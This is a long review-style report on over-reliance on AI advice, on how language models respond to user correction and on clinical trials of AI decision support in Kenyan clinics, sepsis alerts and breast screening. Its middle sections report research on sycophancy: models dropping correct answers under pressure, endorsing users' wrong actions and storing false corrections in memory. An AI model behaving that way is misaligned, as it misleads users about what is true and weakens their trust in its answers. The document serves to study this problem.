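Because acceptance of bad advice fell more than acceptance of good advice, forcing probably made people somewhat better at telling good advice from bad, as well as less willing to accept advice in general. At these rates, forcing raises accuracy only if the AI is right less than about 79% of the time. With an AI that was right 95% of the time, people would score about 65% with forcing and 69% without it. These are rough estimates from rounded averages, and people might respond differently to a better system. Still, they suggest that a hospital shouldn't add a compulsory delay to every alert just because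 the delay reduces over-reliance.

People also rated the forcing designs as more complex than the immediate explanations (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64). Average trust and liking were slightly lower for the forcing designs, but not significantly. When the AI was wrong, people tended to do best with the systems they trusted and liked least, so a company that chose its interface by user satisfaction could easily pick the wrong one.

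Buçinca and colleagues worry that forcing mainly helps people who enjoy difficult thinking, a trait they measured with a short questionnaire. When the AI was wrong, only the half of participants who scored higher on this trait improved significantly on the full task, which included choosing the best replacement. But both halves improved at identifying the ingredient, from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%, so the evidence for unequal benefits is mixed.

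Asking people to answer before they see the AI's advice can reduce the benefit of good advice. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* cites research in which suggestions helped physicians before they had formed a hypothesis but hardly helped afterwards. Romeo and Conti describe a similar trade-off in a study of radiologists and cardiologists. Seeing the AI's answer first improved diagnoses but made wrong advice more harmful, while physicians who answered first sometimes clung to their own view.

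### A traffic light for each answer

Forcing people to think about every case wastes effort on the good answers, so a designer might warn them only about the suspicious ones. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), a preprint posted in June, reports a randomised trial of such a warning. Seventy-two physicians with training in AI worked through six fictitious cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious errors in three of the six.

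One group of physicians saw ChatGPT's recommendations with two cues. The general cue was ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark. The case-specific cue was a numerical accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light, both based on the average of ratings from three other LLMs of different families. The control group saw the recommendations alone. Reviewers who didn't know which group an answer came from scored the physicians' reasoning, and the group with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

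This is the most promising result for interface design, because the physicians were making medical judgments with a recent chatbot and could ignore it. But the confidence interval is wide, and the average covers cases with and without errors. If the whole gain came from the three cases with errors, the gain in those cases would be about 15 points. Physicians may instead have gained partly by accepting more of the good advice once they saw a green light. The trial also tested both cues together. A benchmark figure is the same for every case, so it can make physicians more or less willing to accept advice but can't help them tell good advice from bad. Any improvement in that ability must have come from the case-specific rating and light.

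The light is also advice from machines, so a physician who accepts every green answer and rejects every red one is now deferring to three LLMs instead of one. That may well be an improvement, but it depends on the three models making different mistakes from ChatGPT and from each other.

Suppose that each of the three would approve 20% of ChatGPT's wrong diagnoses. If their errors are independent, all three will approve 0.8% of the wrong diagnoses (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If they all miss the same errors, all three will approve 20%. Averaging their ratings reduces the effect of individual mistakes but not of shared ones. When all three approve a wrong diagnosis, the light turns green and gives the physician more reason to accept it than if there were no light.

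The trial probably understates this danger because the researchers planted the errors, which gave other LLMs a good chance of noticing them. ChatGPT's own mistakes may come from gaps or falsehoods in training text that many developers use, so other LLMs may share them. When Marcoccia and colleagues tested leading models from three companies on their film questions, all three failed on the hardest one.

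In the dermatology study, physicians who thought a source supported CORA's wrong answer gave up their own right one in 15 of 23 cases, which is the closest evidence on what a false green light would do. Researchers would have to repeat the nudge trial with errors the chatbot made naturally to find out how often false green lights occur. They could also base the light on something other than LLMs, such as a drug database or a laboratory result.

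### Training

General training about AI seems to help less than one might hope. The physicians in the same group's 2025 trial had 20 hours of AI-literacy training, and planted errors still lowered their scores. Romeo and Conti describe a study of 9,000 people who identified aircraft with an AI's help. Those who knew least about AI tended to ignore its advice, those who knew a moderate amount relied on it too much, and those who knew most had the best balance. This correlation doesn't show that a course would change how people rely on AI, but it suggests that a short course could make them more willing to use AI before it makes them better at judging it.

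Warnings have a mixed record as well. In another study from the review, 93 people used an AI dashboard to choose job candidates. Telling them that the AI could make mistakes led them to check its recommendations more thoroughly, and people who checked more made better decisions. Stressing that they were responsible for the outcome didn't lead to more checking. In the mammogram study with heatmaps, giving radiologists positive or negative information about AI made no significant difference.

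Knowledge of the subject has a better record of reducing overreliance. Among 210 nurses and physicians who assessed wounds with an AI system, those with specific training in wound care were less likely to agree with its mistakes. That difference might reflect who takes such training. But in a smaller study of loan decisions, giving non-experts knowledge about lending also made them rely less on the AI's wrong predictions. By contrast, the students in Jones and colleagues' study learned from ground-truth feedback which advisor to trust, but not which claims to reject.

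The remedies that help people tell right answers from wrong ones have given them some way to test an answer, such as a visible route through a maze or their own knowledge of wounds. Wording that matches a model's confidence helps people judge which answers are doubtful, but it improves their decisions only if they can act on the doubt. Forcing people to think first mostly makes them accept fewer answers, though it also makes them modestly better at telling right from wrong. Persuasive explanations, longer answers and general accuracy figures mainly change how often people accept answers. The traffic light could help people spot wrong answers if the models behind it don't share the chatbot's mistakes.

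## Whether AI systems take correction well

Sometimes the person spots the AI system's mistake. A doctor who sees a wrong drug dose in a chatbot's answer will say so, and the chatbot should change it. But if the doctor has misremembered the dose, the chatbot should keep its answer and explain why. An AI system can therefore accept correction too readily or too rarely, just as a person taking advice can.

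Researchers test how well AI systems take correction using a version of the judge–advisor design in which the model is the judge. The model answers a question, a scripted user objects, with or without giving a reason, and the model answers again. The researchers count changes from wrong to right and from right to wrong. Changing a right answer to a wrong one is a form of sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy.

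### What a retraction tells the user

Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right, a user objects to every answer, and the model retracts 10% of its right answers and 70% of its wrong ones.

| First answer | Keeps it | Retracts it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Wrong | 6 | 14 | 20 |
| Total | 78 | 22 | 100 |

Before objecting, the user knows only that each answer has an 80% chance of being right. If the model retracts its answer after the objection, there is a 64% chance that the answer was wrong (14 of 22), and if it keeps its answer, there is a 92% chance that the answer was right (72 of 78). Objecting is therefore useful even to someone who knows nothing about the subject, because the model's response shows which answers are more likely to be wrong.

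Now suppose the model retracts half of its answers, whether they are right or wrong. It keeps 40 right answers and 10 wrong ones, and retracts the same number of each. Both groups were 80% right, so the user learns nothing from which answers the model retracts. On questions with two options, a user who accepts the model's final answers would end up with 50 right, compared with 86 from the selective model and 80 from never objecting.

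A model that never retracts anything avoids this damage, but its response is just as uninformative. How informative a retraction is depends on the ratio between the two retraction rates. In the first example the ratio is 7 to 1, so a retraction multiplies the odds of an error by seven.

### The "are you sure?" experiments

Early tests mostly measured how often models changed their answers. In the FlipFlop experiment, which Philippe Laban and colleagues describe in *Are You Sure?* (2023), models did a task such as classifying a piece of text and then faced a challenge such as "Are you sure?" They changed an average of 46% of their answers across ten models and seven tasks, according to *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), and their accuracy fell.

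In another early test, by Sharma and colleagues, the user challenges the model only when its answer is right, so a model that never changed its answer would get a perfect score. According to *No Matter Who You Are* (2026), the user replies, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right."

In *SycEval*, Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) used questions in mathematics and medicine to count both changes from wrong to right, which they call "progressive sycophancy", and changes from right to wrong, which they call "regressive sycophancy". *PARROT* (2025) reports their overall rate as near 58%, but most of those changes were progressive, so the figure greatly overstates the rate of harmful agreement. Simple objections produced the most progressive changes, and objections that cited sources produced the most regressive ones. The dermatology physicians in the study by Chanda and colleagues were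 similarly swayed by cited sources.

In all of these tests, the researchers object according to a script, so an objection is no evidence that the answer is wrong. Real users object more often when the answer is wrong. If a knowledgeable user disputes 60% of a model's wrong answers and 5% of its right ones, and the model is right 80% of the time, three-quarters of the disputed answers will be wrong. Giving way to that user would usually be correct, although the same policy would score poorly in a scripted test.

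### Too attached to an answer and too easily moved

Chatbots also repeat mistakes after a user has pointed them out. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, found both problems in the same models. They mainly tested Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, by asking it to choose between two latitudes for a city. In a second prompt, they told Gemma that another LLM had agreed, had disagreed, or had given an answer that was not shown. They had invented this other LLM, and they told Gemma it had an accuracy of between 50% and 100%. Gemma could see its own first answer in half of the trials, and in the other half the researchers replaced it with "xx". They could not have run this comparison on people, because people can't forget their first answer on request.

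When given opposing advice, Gemma changed 85% of its answers if they were hidden from it and 39% if they were shown. When it was shown its answer and given no advice, it never changed the answer, and its confidence rose to about 21 percentage points above the ideal level.

Opposing advice still moved Gemma's confidence too far. With the first answer hidden, it lowered confidence by about 2.6 times as much as Bayesian updating would justify, while supporting advice moved confidence by roughly the right amount. The table shows how this affected Gemma's decisions. On a question with two options, an ideal reasoner switches answers only if the advisor is more likely to be right than it is.

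| Stated accuracy of the opposing advice | Ideal reasoner switches if its confidence is below | Gemma usually switched if its confidence was below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

Advice that is right half the time is useless on such a question, yet Gemma usually followed it unless its confidence in its own answer was fairly high. The prompt also stated that the other LLM had trained on the same data, which is a reason to give that LLM's disagreement even less weight.

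In ordinary conversations a model can see what it said before, so both biases operate at once. When Gemma could see its earlier answer, the biases partly cancelled, and its confidence was only about 9 points too high on average. But these models are now old, and the advice came with a stated accuracy, unlike a user's objection.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) supports the first half of the finding. It found that six open-weight models were up to 26% more confident in their own answers than in identical answers from a user. Presenting a model's answer as if the user had written it reduced the overconfidence.

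### Measurements on 2026 models

The most detailed recent test covers eleven commercial models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) replayed about 760,000 short conversations in which a model had given an answer and a user responded with one scripted line. They also ran each conversation without that line, because models sometimes change their answers when merely asked again. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so about 26% of the time on longer arithmetic problems.

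In one task, the models judged whether the narrator of a short story had done something wrong. The user then either stated the opposite opinion fairly confidently or mildly questioned the verdict without offering another. The table shows by how many percentage points each reply raised the rate of changed verdicts.

| Model | Opposite opinion | Mild challenge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 38.1 | 4.7 |
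| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 | 21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 | 15.2 |

A model's sensitivity to one kind of objection was almost uncorrelated with its sensitivity to the other (the average correlation was −0.01), so sycophancy scores can rank the same models very differently depending on which objection they use. Opus 5 kept its verdicts under both kinds. Across all the models, the effects were nearly 40 points larger on stories where a model's own verdict varied from one attempt to the next. Shifting more when unsure is reasonable, but users also most need an independent view in those cases.

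The stories have no agreed right answers, so Huang and Zhang also gave six of the models arithmetic problems. Sonnet 4.6 behaved much like the selective model in the worked example. Objections often led it to redo the calculation, and when it showed its working, it reached the right side 85% to 94% of the time. Haiku 4.5 mostly switched without showing its working. When faced with the confident opinion, it gave up right answers more often than wrong ones, so a retraction was, if anything, a sign that its original answer had been right.

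In a further experiment, the researchers planted a full written calculation in Sonnet 4.6's first answer, sometimes with a mistake in it. The model abandoned correct calculations 6% of the time under one kind of challenge and 4% under another, while it abandoned faulty ones 57% and 38% of the time. If a model is right 80% of the time, these rates would make a retracted answer about 70% likely to be wrong under either challenge. Sonnet 4.6 corrected a wrong answer less often when a plausible derivation supported it. This part of the study used only 21 problem settings, and the results varied when the researchers tried new ones.

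Nine of the eleven models ran with little or no extended reasoning, so they may do better in normal use. In *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025), reasoning versions of a model were up to 21.6% less sycophantic than other versions, and larger models were up to 81.4% less sycophantic than smaller ones.

Whether an objection corrects an error also depends on the answer the user supplies with it. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, separated the effect of objecting from the effect of the supplied answer, mostly using small open models and short factual questions. Telling a model that it was wrong unsettled right answers but rarely corrected wrong ones. Of 81 errors that one model had already repeated, asking again fixed two, starting a new chat fixed none, and supplying the right answer fixed 75% to 95%, depending on the wording. But supplying a plausible wrong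 answer also led models to drop many right ones, so the models were mostly adopting whatever the user supplied.

This differs from Sonnet 4.6's performance partly because the tasks were different. If a question has only two options, telling the model it's wrong gives away the answer, but on an open question the model still has to find another answer. It can do that by redoing a sum, but not when the answer is a fact it never learned.

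Other tests also show a difference between being willing to change an answer and judging well when to change it. Sinha (2026), in *SycoBench-600*, tested whether seven assistants accepted correct suggestions and resisted incorrect ones, and found that assistants that readily changed their answers were not necessarily selective about when they did so. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) found that when the pressure came from other AI systems' answers, unanimous wrong answers increased harmful changes much more than unanimous right answers increased helpful ones. Asking the models to reason or reflect first didn't reliably fix this.

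In *Who Flips?* (2026), Kim and Khashabi found that LLMs often deferred to a counterargument in conversation even when they could pick out the correct response when shown the two side by side. A user in a dispute with a chatbot might therefore do better to open a new conversation and present both answers without saying whose they are.

### Why training can reward agreement

The usual explanation for sycophancy is that developers train models on people's approval. People compare two answers and choose the one they prefer. A second model, called a reward model, learns to predict their choices, and the developer then adjusts the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If people choose the answer that agrees with them slightly too often, the reward model learns to give agreement higher scores, and the chatbot learns to agree even when the user is wrong. *How RLHF Amplifies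 Sycophancy* (2026) traces this process from biased comparisons to a more agreeable model.

Sharma and colleagues found that both people and reward models often prefer well-written sycophantic answers. A rater who doesn't know the right answer will struggle to reward it, but can easily tell whether a reply is pleasant. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it made the model too flattering.

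Yet most sycophancy may not begin with approval. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. The first stage teaches a model to predict text, the second to imitate example answers, and the third to produce answers that people prefer. The table shows average scores across the three models, with higher scores meaning more sycophancy.

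| Test | After text prediction | After example answers | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoning right answers under pressure | 68% | 55% | 52% | 52% |
| Agreeing with the user's stated opinions | 72% | 85% | 89% | 93% |
| Affirming the user in personal matters | 47% | 78% | 79% | 78% |

Most of the increase in the second and third tests came from training the models to imitate example answers, before preference training began. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine combinations of model and test, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Yang and colleagues conclude that developers should look for sycophancy in all their training data and blame users' preferences less.

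The results count against a simple version of the usual explanation. They are weaker evidence about commercial chatbots, which are much larger and may learn from their own users' ratings. The example answers could also have come from people or models that had already learned to please, in which case approval would still be an indirect cause.

### Sycophantic advice and trust

People like being agreed with, so a system that agrees with them may gain more trust than it deserves. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that eleven models endorsed users' past or planned actions 49% more often than people did. The models also sided with the user in 51% of a set of disputes from a Reddit forum where members had judged the user to be in the wrong.

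In the experiment closest to ordinary use, 800 people each discussed a conflict from their own lives with one of two versions of a chatbot, one that endorsed their behaviour and one that disapproved of it. People who had talked to the endorsing version rated themselves as 25% more in the right and 10% less willing to make amends. These differences were larger in two experiments with imagined conflicts.

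People also trusted the endorsing chatbot more. In the experiments with imagined and real conflicts, they rated its competence 6% to 8% higher and its integrity 6% to 9% higher, and they were 13% more likely to say they would return to it. Some described it as "objective" or "honest" even though it had only repeated their view. Cheng and colleagues also told some participants that a response came from an AI and others that it came from a person. People rated the supposed AI lower, but the label did not significantly change how much the response affected their judgment.

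The studies had no neutral chatbot, so some of the gap may come from people disliking criticism and becoming more contrite after it. Nobody knows who was right in the real conflicts, so a participant who felt more justified after the conversation wasn't necessarily mistaken. The evidence of distorted judgment is stronger for the imagined conflicts, which came from cases where the forum had ruled against the user.

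The findings on trust complicate the idea that users learn from experience how much to trust a chatbot. A user who isn't told which answers were correct may treat the chatbot's agreement as confirmation that both of them are right. If the chatbot always adopts the user's view, they will always end up agreeing, but they will be right exactly as often as the user would have been alone.

However, people dislike some kinds of sycophancy. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), which drew on ratings from 877 people, found that they viewed a chatbot's excitement favourably and its obsequiousness unfavourably. Uncritical agreement had mixed associations. Sycophancy was also associated with perceived empathy, which makes it harder for a designer to remove the sycophancy and keep the empathy.

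### Long conversations and memory

How readily a model agrees with a user seems to depend more on what it learns about them than on the length of the conversation. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) tested 14 models and found that giving them a profile of the user increased inappropriate agreement in all 14, by 0.3 to 21 percentage points. Earlier conversation that revealed personal details increased it in 13. Adding 32,000 tokens (roughly, word fragments) of analytical conversation with no personal content slightly reduced it. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) also found that stored profiles tended to increase agreement, with exceptions such as Llama 4 Scout.

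When a user corrects a chatbot, its acknowledgement is a poor guide to what it has changed, even within one conversation. In *Clarification Is Not Correction* (2026), models acknowledged 93.5% of corrections to coding tasks but properly revised the work in only 86.4% of cases. On writing tasks, they acknowledged 84.0% of corrections and properly revised the work in 94.3% of cases.

*From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) explains that, by default, an LLM keeps nothing between conversations. Many products therefore save notes about a user and insert them into later prompts. A programmer who wants tests in a separate folder must repeat the request in every session unless the product has saved it. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) found people referring to earlier sessions as though the model could see them. These users may wrongly believe that what they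 taught the system in one chat will carry over to the next.

Memory preserves false corrections as readily as true ones. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) studied personal agents that accept a user's false claim and write it into their notes. With one agent, editing the notes over two turns reduced later failures from 35.3% to 29.9%, although about three-quarters of the saved claims remained. Editing the notes worked better than retracting the claim in conversation. Giving the agent a strong instruction before it saved anything worked about as well as editing, with a failure rate of 29.3%. *When Errors Become Memories* (2026) likewise found that errors persisted mainly through stored memory, and that repairing the memory worked better than repairing the conversation alone. Users can't reliably make either repair if they can't see what a product has stored about them.

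### Correction and control

A system that resists correction is hard to oversee. If hospital software kept ordering fluids for Hart's patient after he had explained about her kidneys, its general accuracy wouldn't help her. But a system that drops every warning when someone objects can't catch anyone's mistakes. If a nurse wrongly dismissed a sepsis alert, the software would stop warning her when she most needed the warning.

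Designers can resolve part of this conflict by treating instructions and factual claims differently. The software can let a clinician cancel an order at once and still display the readings that triggered the alert. The clinician keeps control of the treatment, and the software's assessment changes only if she supplies a reason or new evidence.

*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) argues that efforts to reduce sycophancy can also weaken a model's ability to change its answer when it should. A developer who reports only that a new model changes fewer answers under pressure hasn't ruled this out, because a model that resisted valid corrections would also change fewer answers.

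Separating instructions from claims doesn't help when an action depends on whether a claim is true. Suppose a user tells a coding agent to delete some files and wrongly says that a backup exists. The agent would destroy the files if it accepted the claim, but refusing outright would take the decision away from their owner. It could usually check for the backup in a few seconds before deleting anything.

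## Whether accepting automated correction improves outcomes

A corrected answer is useful only if it leads to a better outcome, such as a patient recovering, but most experiments on AI advice measure only the answer. Two studies at Penda Health, which runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya, measured what happened to patients when software checked clinicians' work.

### How AI Consult works

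Most of Penda's patients see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and can diagnose and prescribe without a doctor. A tool called AI Consult checks the electronic record as the officer fills it in. Each time the officer moves on from an important field, such as the diagnosis or the medications, the tool sends the notes, without the patient's name, to OpenAI's GPT-4o. A green tick means the model found no problem. A yellow bell means it found a moderate concern, which the officer can open or ignore. A red alert is a pop-up that the officer must acknowledge before continuing, but they don't have to change the record.

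Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, thought he had a cold. A yellow alert prompted her to check his heart because it was beating fast, and she heard a murmur through her stethoscope. A specialist confirmed a heart defect. Njeri says she would have sent the child home without the alert.

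### The 2025 study

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which Penda Health gave an AI decision support tool to a random half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. The paper reports 39,849 visits, but its table gives 20,589 visits with the tool, which would make the total 39,579. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) gives 20,859 visits with the tool, so two digits seem to have been swapped. A panel of 108 physicians, who didn't know which clinicians had the tool, looked for errors in a random sample of 5,666 records.

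| Type of error | Reduction with the tool | 95% confidence interval | Visits per error prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 32% | 22% to 41% | 11 |
| Ordering tests | 10% | 1% to 19% | 28 |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 7% to 24% | 18 |
| Treatment | 13% | 7% to 18% | 14 |

The tool reduced treatment errors by 12.7%, preventing one error in every 13.9 visits. This implies that physicians rating the records found such errors in about 57% of visits without the tool and still found them in about 49% with it. These rates are rough because two physicians who rated the same record often disagreed about whether it contained an error, but random disagreement would tend to hide a difference between the groups rather than create one.

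The results in the table come from the second part of the study. In the first month, clinicians with the tool left red alerts unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, about the same as in the comparison group, where the tool ran but nobody saw its alerts. Diagnostic errors fell by only 6% and treatment errors by 4%, and both reductions could have been due to chance. Penda then began coaching clinicians and showing them how their rate of unresolved alerts compared with their colleagues'. The rate fell to 20%, while the comparison group's stayed at about 40%. The 13% and 16% reductions therefore resulted from the tool and the coaching together.

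Coaching people to clear alerts is a good idea only if the alerts are informative. The diagnosis alerts were informative, as physicians found diagnostic errors in 46% of visits that ended on red and 21% of those that ended on green. But a third of the visits that ended on green for treatment contained a treatment error. For tests, the colours were uninformative, with errors in 29% of visits that ended on red, 33% on yellow and 31% on green.

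Among clinicians with the tool, the share of visits with an initial red alert also fell from 45% to 35%, while in the comparison group it stayed between 45% and 50%. Korom and colleagues conclude that clinicians learned to avoid common mistakes. They may also have learned to write records that GPT-4o flags less often. Alert counts can't separate these two effects or show whether clinicians would do as well without the tool.

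When Penda phoned patients eight days after their visits, 3.8% of those in the AI group and 4.3% of those in the non-AI group were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only about 39% of patients answered. Patients' behaviour can also be a poor measure of the quality of their care. Those who had received inappropriate medication were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%, compared with 12.3%), perhaps because they had got the medicine they came for.

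OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis, and most of the researchers came from OpenAI and Penda. The obvious next step was an independent trial with patients' health as its main outcome.

### The 2026 trial

In June 2026, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues reported that trial in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients, of whom 9,347 entered the main analysis. The design was cluster-randomised, meaning that all patients who saw a given officer were in the same group.

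The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. It included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, and being harmed by a missed diagnosis or a wrong prescription. Six family physicians decided which cases counted, without knowing which group a patient was in.

The tool improved the records. With the tool, the odds of a better rating were 1.74 times as high for diagnoses and 1.71 times as high for treatment plans. An odds ratio of 1.74 means that if half of the diagnoses would have reached a given standard without the tool, about 64% would reach it with the tool.

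Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%). After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). An odds ratio below 1 means lower odds of treatment failure in the AI group, but this interval includes 1, so the trial didn't establish a benefit.

### How the raw and adjusted figures can disagree

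The raw count shows slightly more failures with the tool, but the adjusted result suggests about a quarter fewer. Agweyu and colleagues don't explain the reversal, but a likely reason is how patients were spread across the clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the tool and 401 saw one without it. At Pipeline, the numbers were 90 and 585. If failures are more common at some clinics than others, this uneven split can distort the total.

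Here is a made-up example with two clinics. The tool cuts failures by a quarter at each of them.

| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 36 of 3,000 (1.2%) | 9 of 1,000 (0.9%) |
| Both clinics | 76 of 4,000 (1.9%) | 99 of 4,000 (2.5%) |

The tool looks harmful in the bottom row because most of the patients whose clinicians used it were at the clinic with sicker patients. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. Adjusting for clinic means comparing patients within each clinic and then combining the results, which shows the tool's benefit.

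The adjusted figure is the better estimate for the trial, and it came from the researchers' main analysis. But it depends on a statistical model, and 196 failures across 16 clinics is little data for fitting one. The researchers add that the estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because their method pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average. Michigan Public reports the result as a 23% decrease in treatment failures and notes that it wasn't statistically significant, but a reader wouldn't guess that the AI group had more failures.

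### What clinicians did with red alerts

Experts also reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial. They rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 91.8% of cases, unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4.2%, and neutral in the rest. They then judged whether each clinician's decision to follow or not follow the advice was justified.

| Clinician's response | Alerts | Response justified |
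|---|---|---|
| Followed the advice fully | 195 | 180 (92%) |
| Followed it partly | 573 | 86 (15%) |
| Didn't follow it | 232 | 18 (8%) |
| Total | 1,000 | 284 (28%) |

Experts found 71.6% of the decisions unjustified, but about two-thirds of these came from clinicians who had followed part of the advice. An officer who changed a prescription as advised but skipped a recommended test could be counted in this group. Clinicians seem to have left a lot of useful advice unused, but the figure doesn't mean that 71.6% of these patients received bad care.

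The experts had also read the AI's advice, which may have influenced which decisions they considered right. They judged from the record, while the officer had the patient in the room. In the 2025 study, one clinician complained of getting red alerts for prescribing injections even after documenting that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep medicine down.

An earlier version of the tool, which gave advice only when a clinician clicked a button, showed a more worrying pattern. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had physicians review 1,469 uses of it from 2024. The physicians judged 115 of the responses potentially harmful, and 67 of those (58%) affected the final record, but clinicians acted on only 22% of the beneficial advice. Based on the review's own counts, the rate for beneficial advice appears to be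 about 25%, because the lower figure seems to include cases in which the tool gave no helpful advice. Follow-up found no patients who had come to harm.

Clinicians' apparent preference for the bad advice may partly reflect how little they had to do to follow it. When the researchers re-examined the most serious cases, most involved omissions, such as the tool endorsing a wrong treatment that was already in the clinician's notes. Clinicians counted as following that kind of advice if they did nothing, whereas following good advice usually meant changing something.

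### Why the patients did no better

The researchers' first explanation for the trial's result is that treatment failure was too rare for the trial to detect a modest benefit. They write that failures were rarer than expected, but the control group's failure rate was 2.0%, exactly what they had assumed. The problem was that they had designed the trial to detect a fall to 1%, and a tool that reduced treatment errors by 13% was unlikely to halve treatment failures.

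If failures also fell by 13%, from 2.0% to 1.74%, researchers would need roughly 130,000 patients to have the usual 80% chance of detecting the difference. This estimate uses the trial's allowance for clustering. Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's authors, told Michigan Public that a trial would need about 139,000.

Even that may be optimistic, because most errors in primary care don't produce a measurable failure. Alastair Denniston, another author, points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many patients have illnesses that get better by themselves. The 2025 study supports him. Physicians found treatment errors in more than half of the visits without the tool, yet about 96% of the patients who answered the phone said they felt better. Some benefits would also arrive too late to be counted, since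 a child with an undiagnosed heart defect might seem fine for 14 days.

Partial adherence probably mattered too. The trial added no incentives to use the tool, and in 2025 the tool had little effect until Penda began coaching people. The trial also began four days after the 2025 study ended, at the same company, so some officers in the control group had probably used AI Consult the week before. If they had learned from it, the two groups would have been more alike from the start.

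These explanations all assume that the tool improved care and that the trial failed to detect the benefit. The tool may instead have improved the notes more than the care. Where the researchers checked specific decisions, they found little change. Officers with the tool made the right decision about antibiotics for 42% of the feverish patients in one subgroup, compared with 46% without it. They were also no more likely to start treatment for newly diagnosed high blood pressure. The subgroups were small, so this isn't strong evidence against the tool, but it is a reason not to assume that better notes mean healthier patients.

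The trial rules out a large benefit. It estimates an average of 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to 1 more. The model costs about 4 cents per patient, so at the average estimate each failure avoided would cost about $8 in model fees. A clinic could reasonably use the tool given these estimates, provided it takes little staff time. In 2025, the median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it, but during the trial the median was 11 minutes in both groups.

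### Sepsis alerts

The evidence for TREWS, the sepsis alert system, looks much stronger. *Prospective, multi-site study of patient outcomes after implementation of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system for sepsis* (Adams, Henry and colleagues, 2022) covers 6,877 patients whom the system had flagged before they received antibiotics. After adjustment, patients' risk of dying in hospital was 3.3 percentage points lower if a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than if nobody did.

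But no one assigned patients at random to have their alerts confirmed, and doctors who already suspect sepsis will probably be quicker both to confirm the alert and to treat the patient. In the following made-up example, the alert has no effect on anyone. Doctors already suspect sepsis in half of the patients, and those patients are less likely to die because their treatment starts sooner.

| | Alert confirmed | Alert not confirmed |
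|---|---|---|
| Doctor already suspected sepsis | 40 of 400 die (10%) | 10 of 100 die (10%) |
| Doctor didn't suspect sepsis | 40 of 200 die (20%) | 60 of 300 die (20%) |
| Total | 80 of 600 die (13.3%) | 70 of 400 die (17.5%) |

Patients whose alerts are confirmed have a death rate 4.2 percentage points lower, although the alert saved nobody. The bias could also be in the opposite direction if the most obvious cases are the sickest. Adams and colleagues adjusted for how ill the patients were, but medical records don't include everything a doctor suspects.

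The same problem can arise in a randomised trial. StatsChat (2026), a statistics blog, discusses a trial of an AI stethoscope that doctors used less and less. The trial's researchers also compared patients examined with the device to similar patients in the control group. Those examined with it had 2.3 times the rate of detected heart failure and 3.5 times the rate of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. StatsChat points out that randomisation no longer protects this comparison, because doctors chose whom to examine with the device.

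AI Consult's result would probably also look better if the researchers had counted only the patients whose officers followed the advice. They counted all patients, which makes the result much more trustworthy.

### Breast screening

Breast screening is a better setting for finding a benefit because the disease is serious, the software has one narrow job, and cancers that screening missed often come to light later. In MASAI, a Swedish trial, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with or without AI. Two radiologists read each mammogram in the group without AI. In the AI group, software marked suspicious areas for the radiologists and scored the risk of cancer. Two radiologists read the mammograms with the highest scores, and one read the rest. This arrangement cut the number of readings by 44%.

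Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported the two-year results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. The important new figure was the number of interval cancers, meaning cancers diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next one.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

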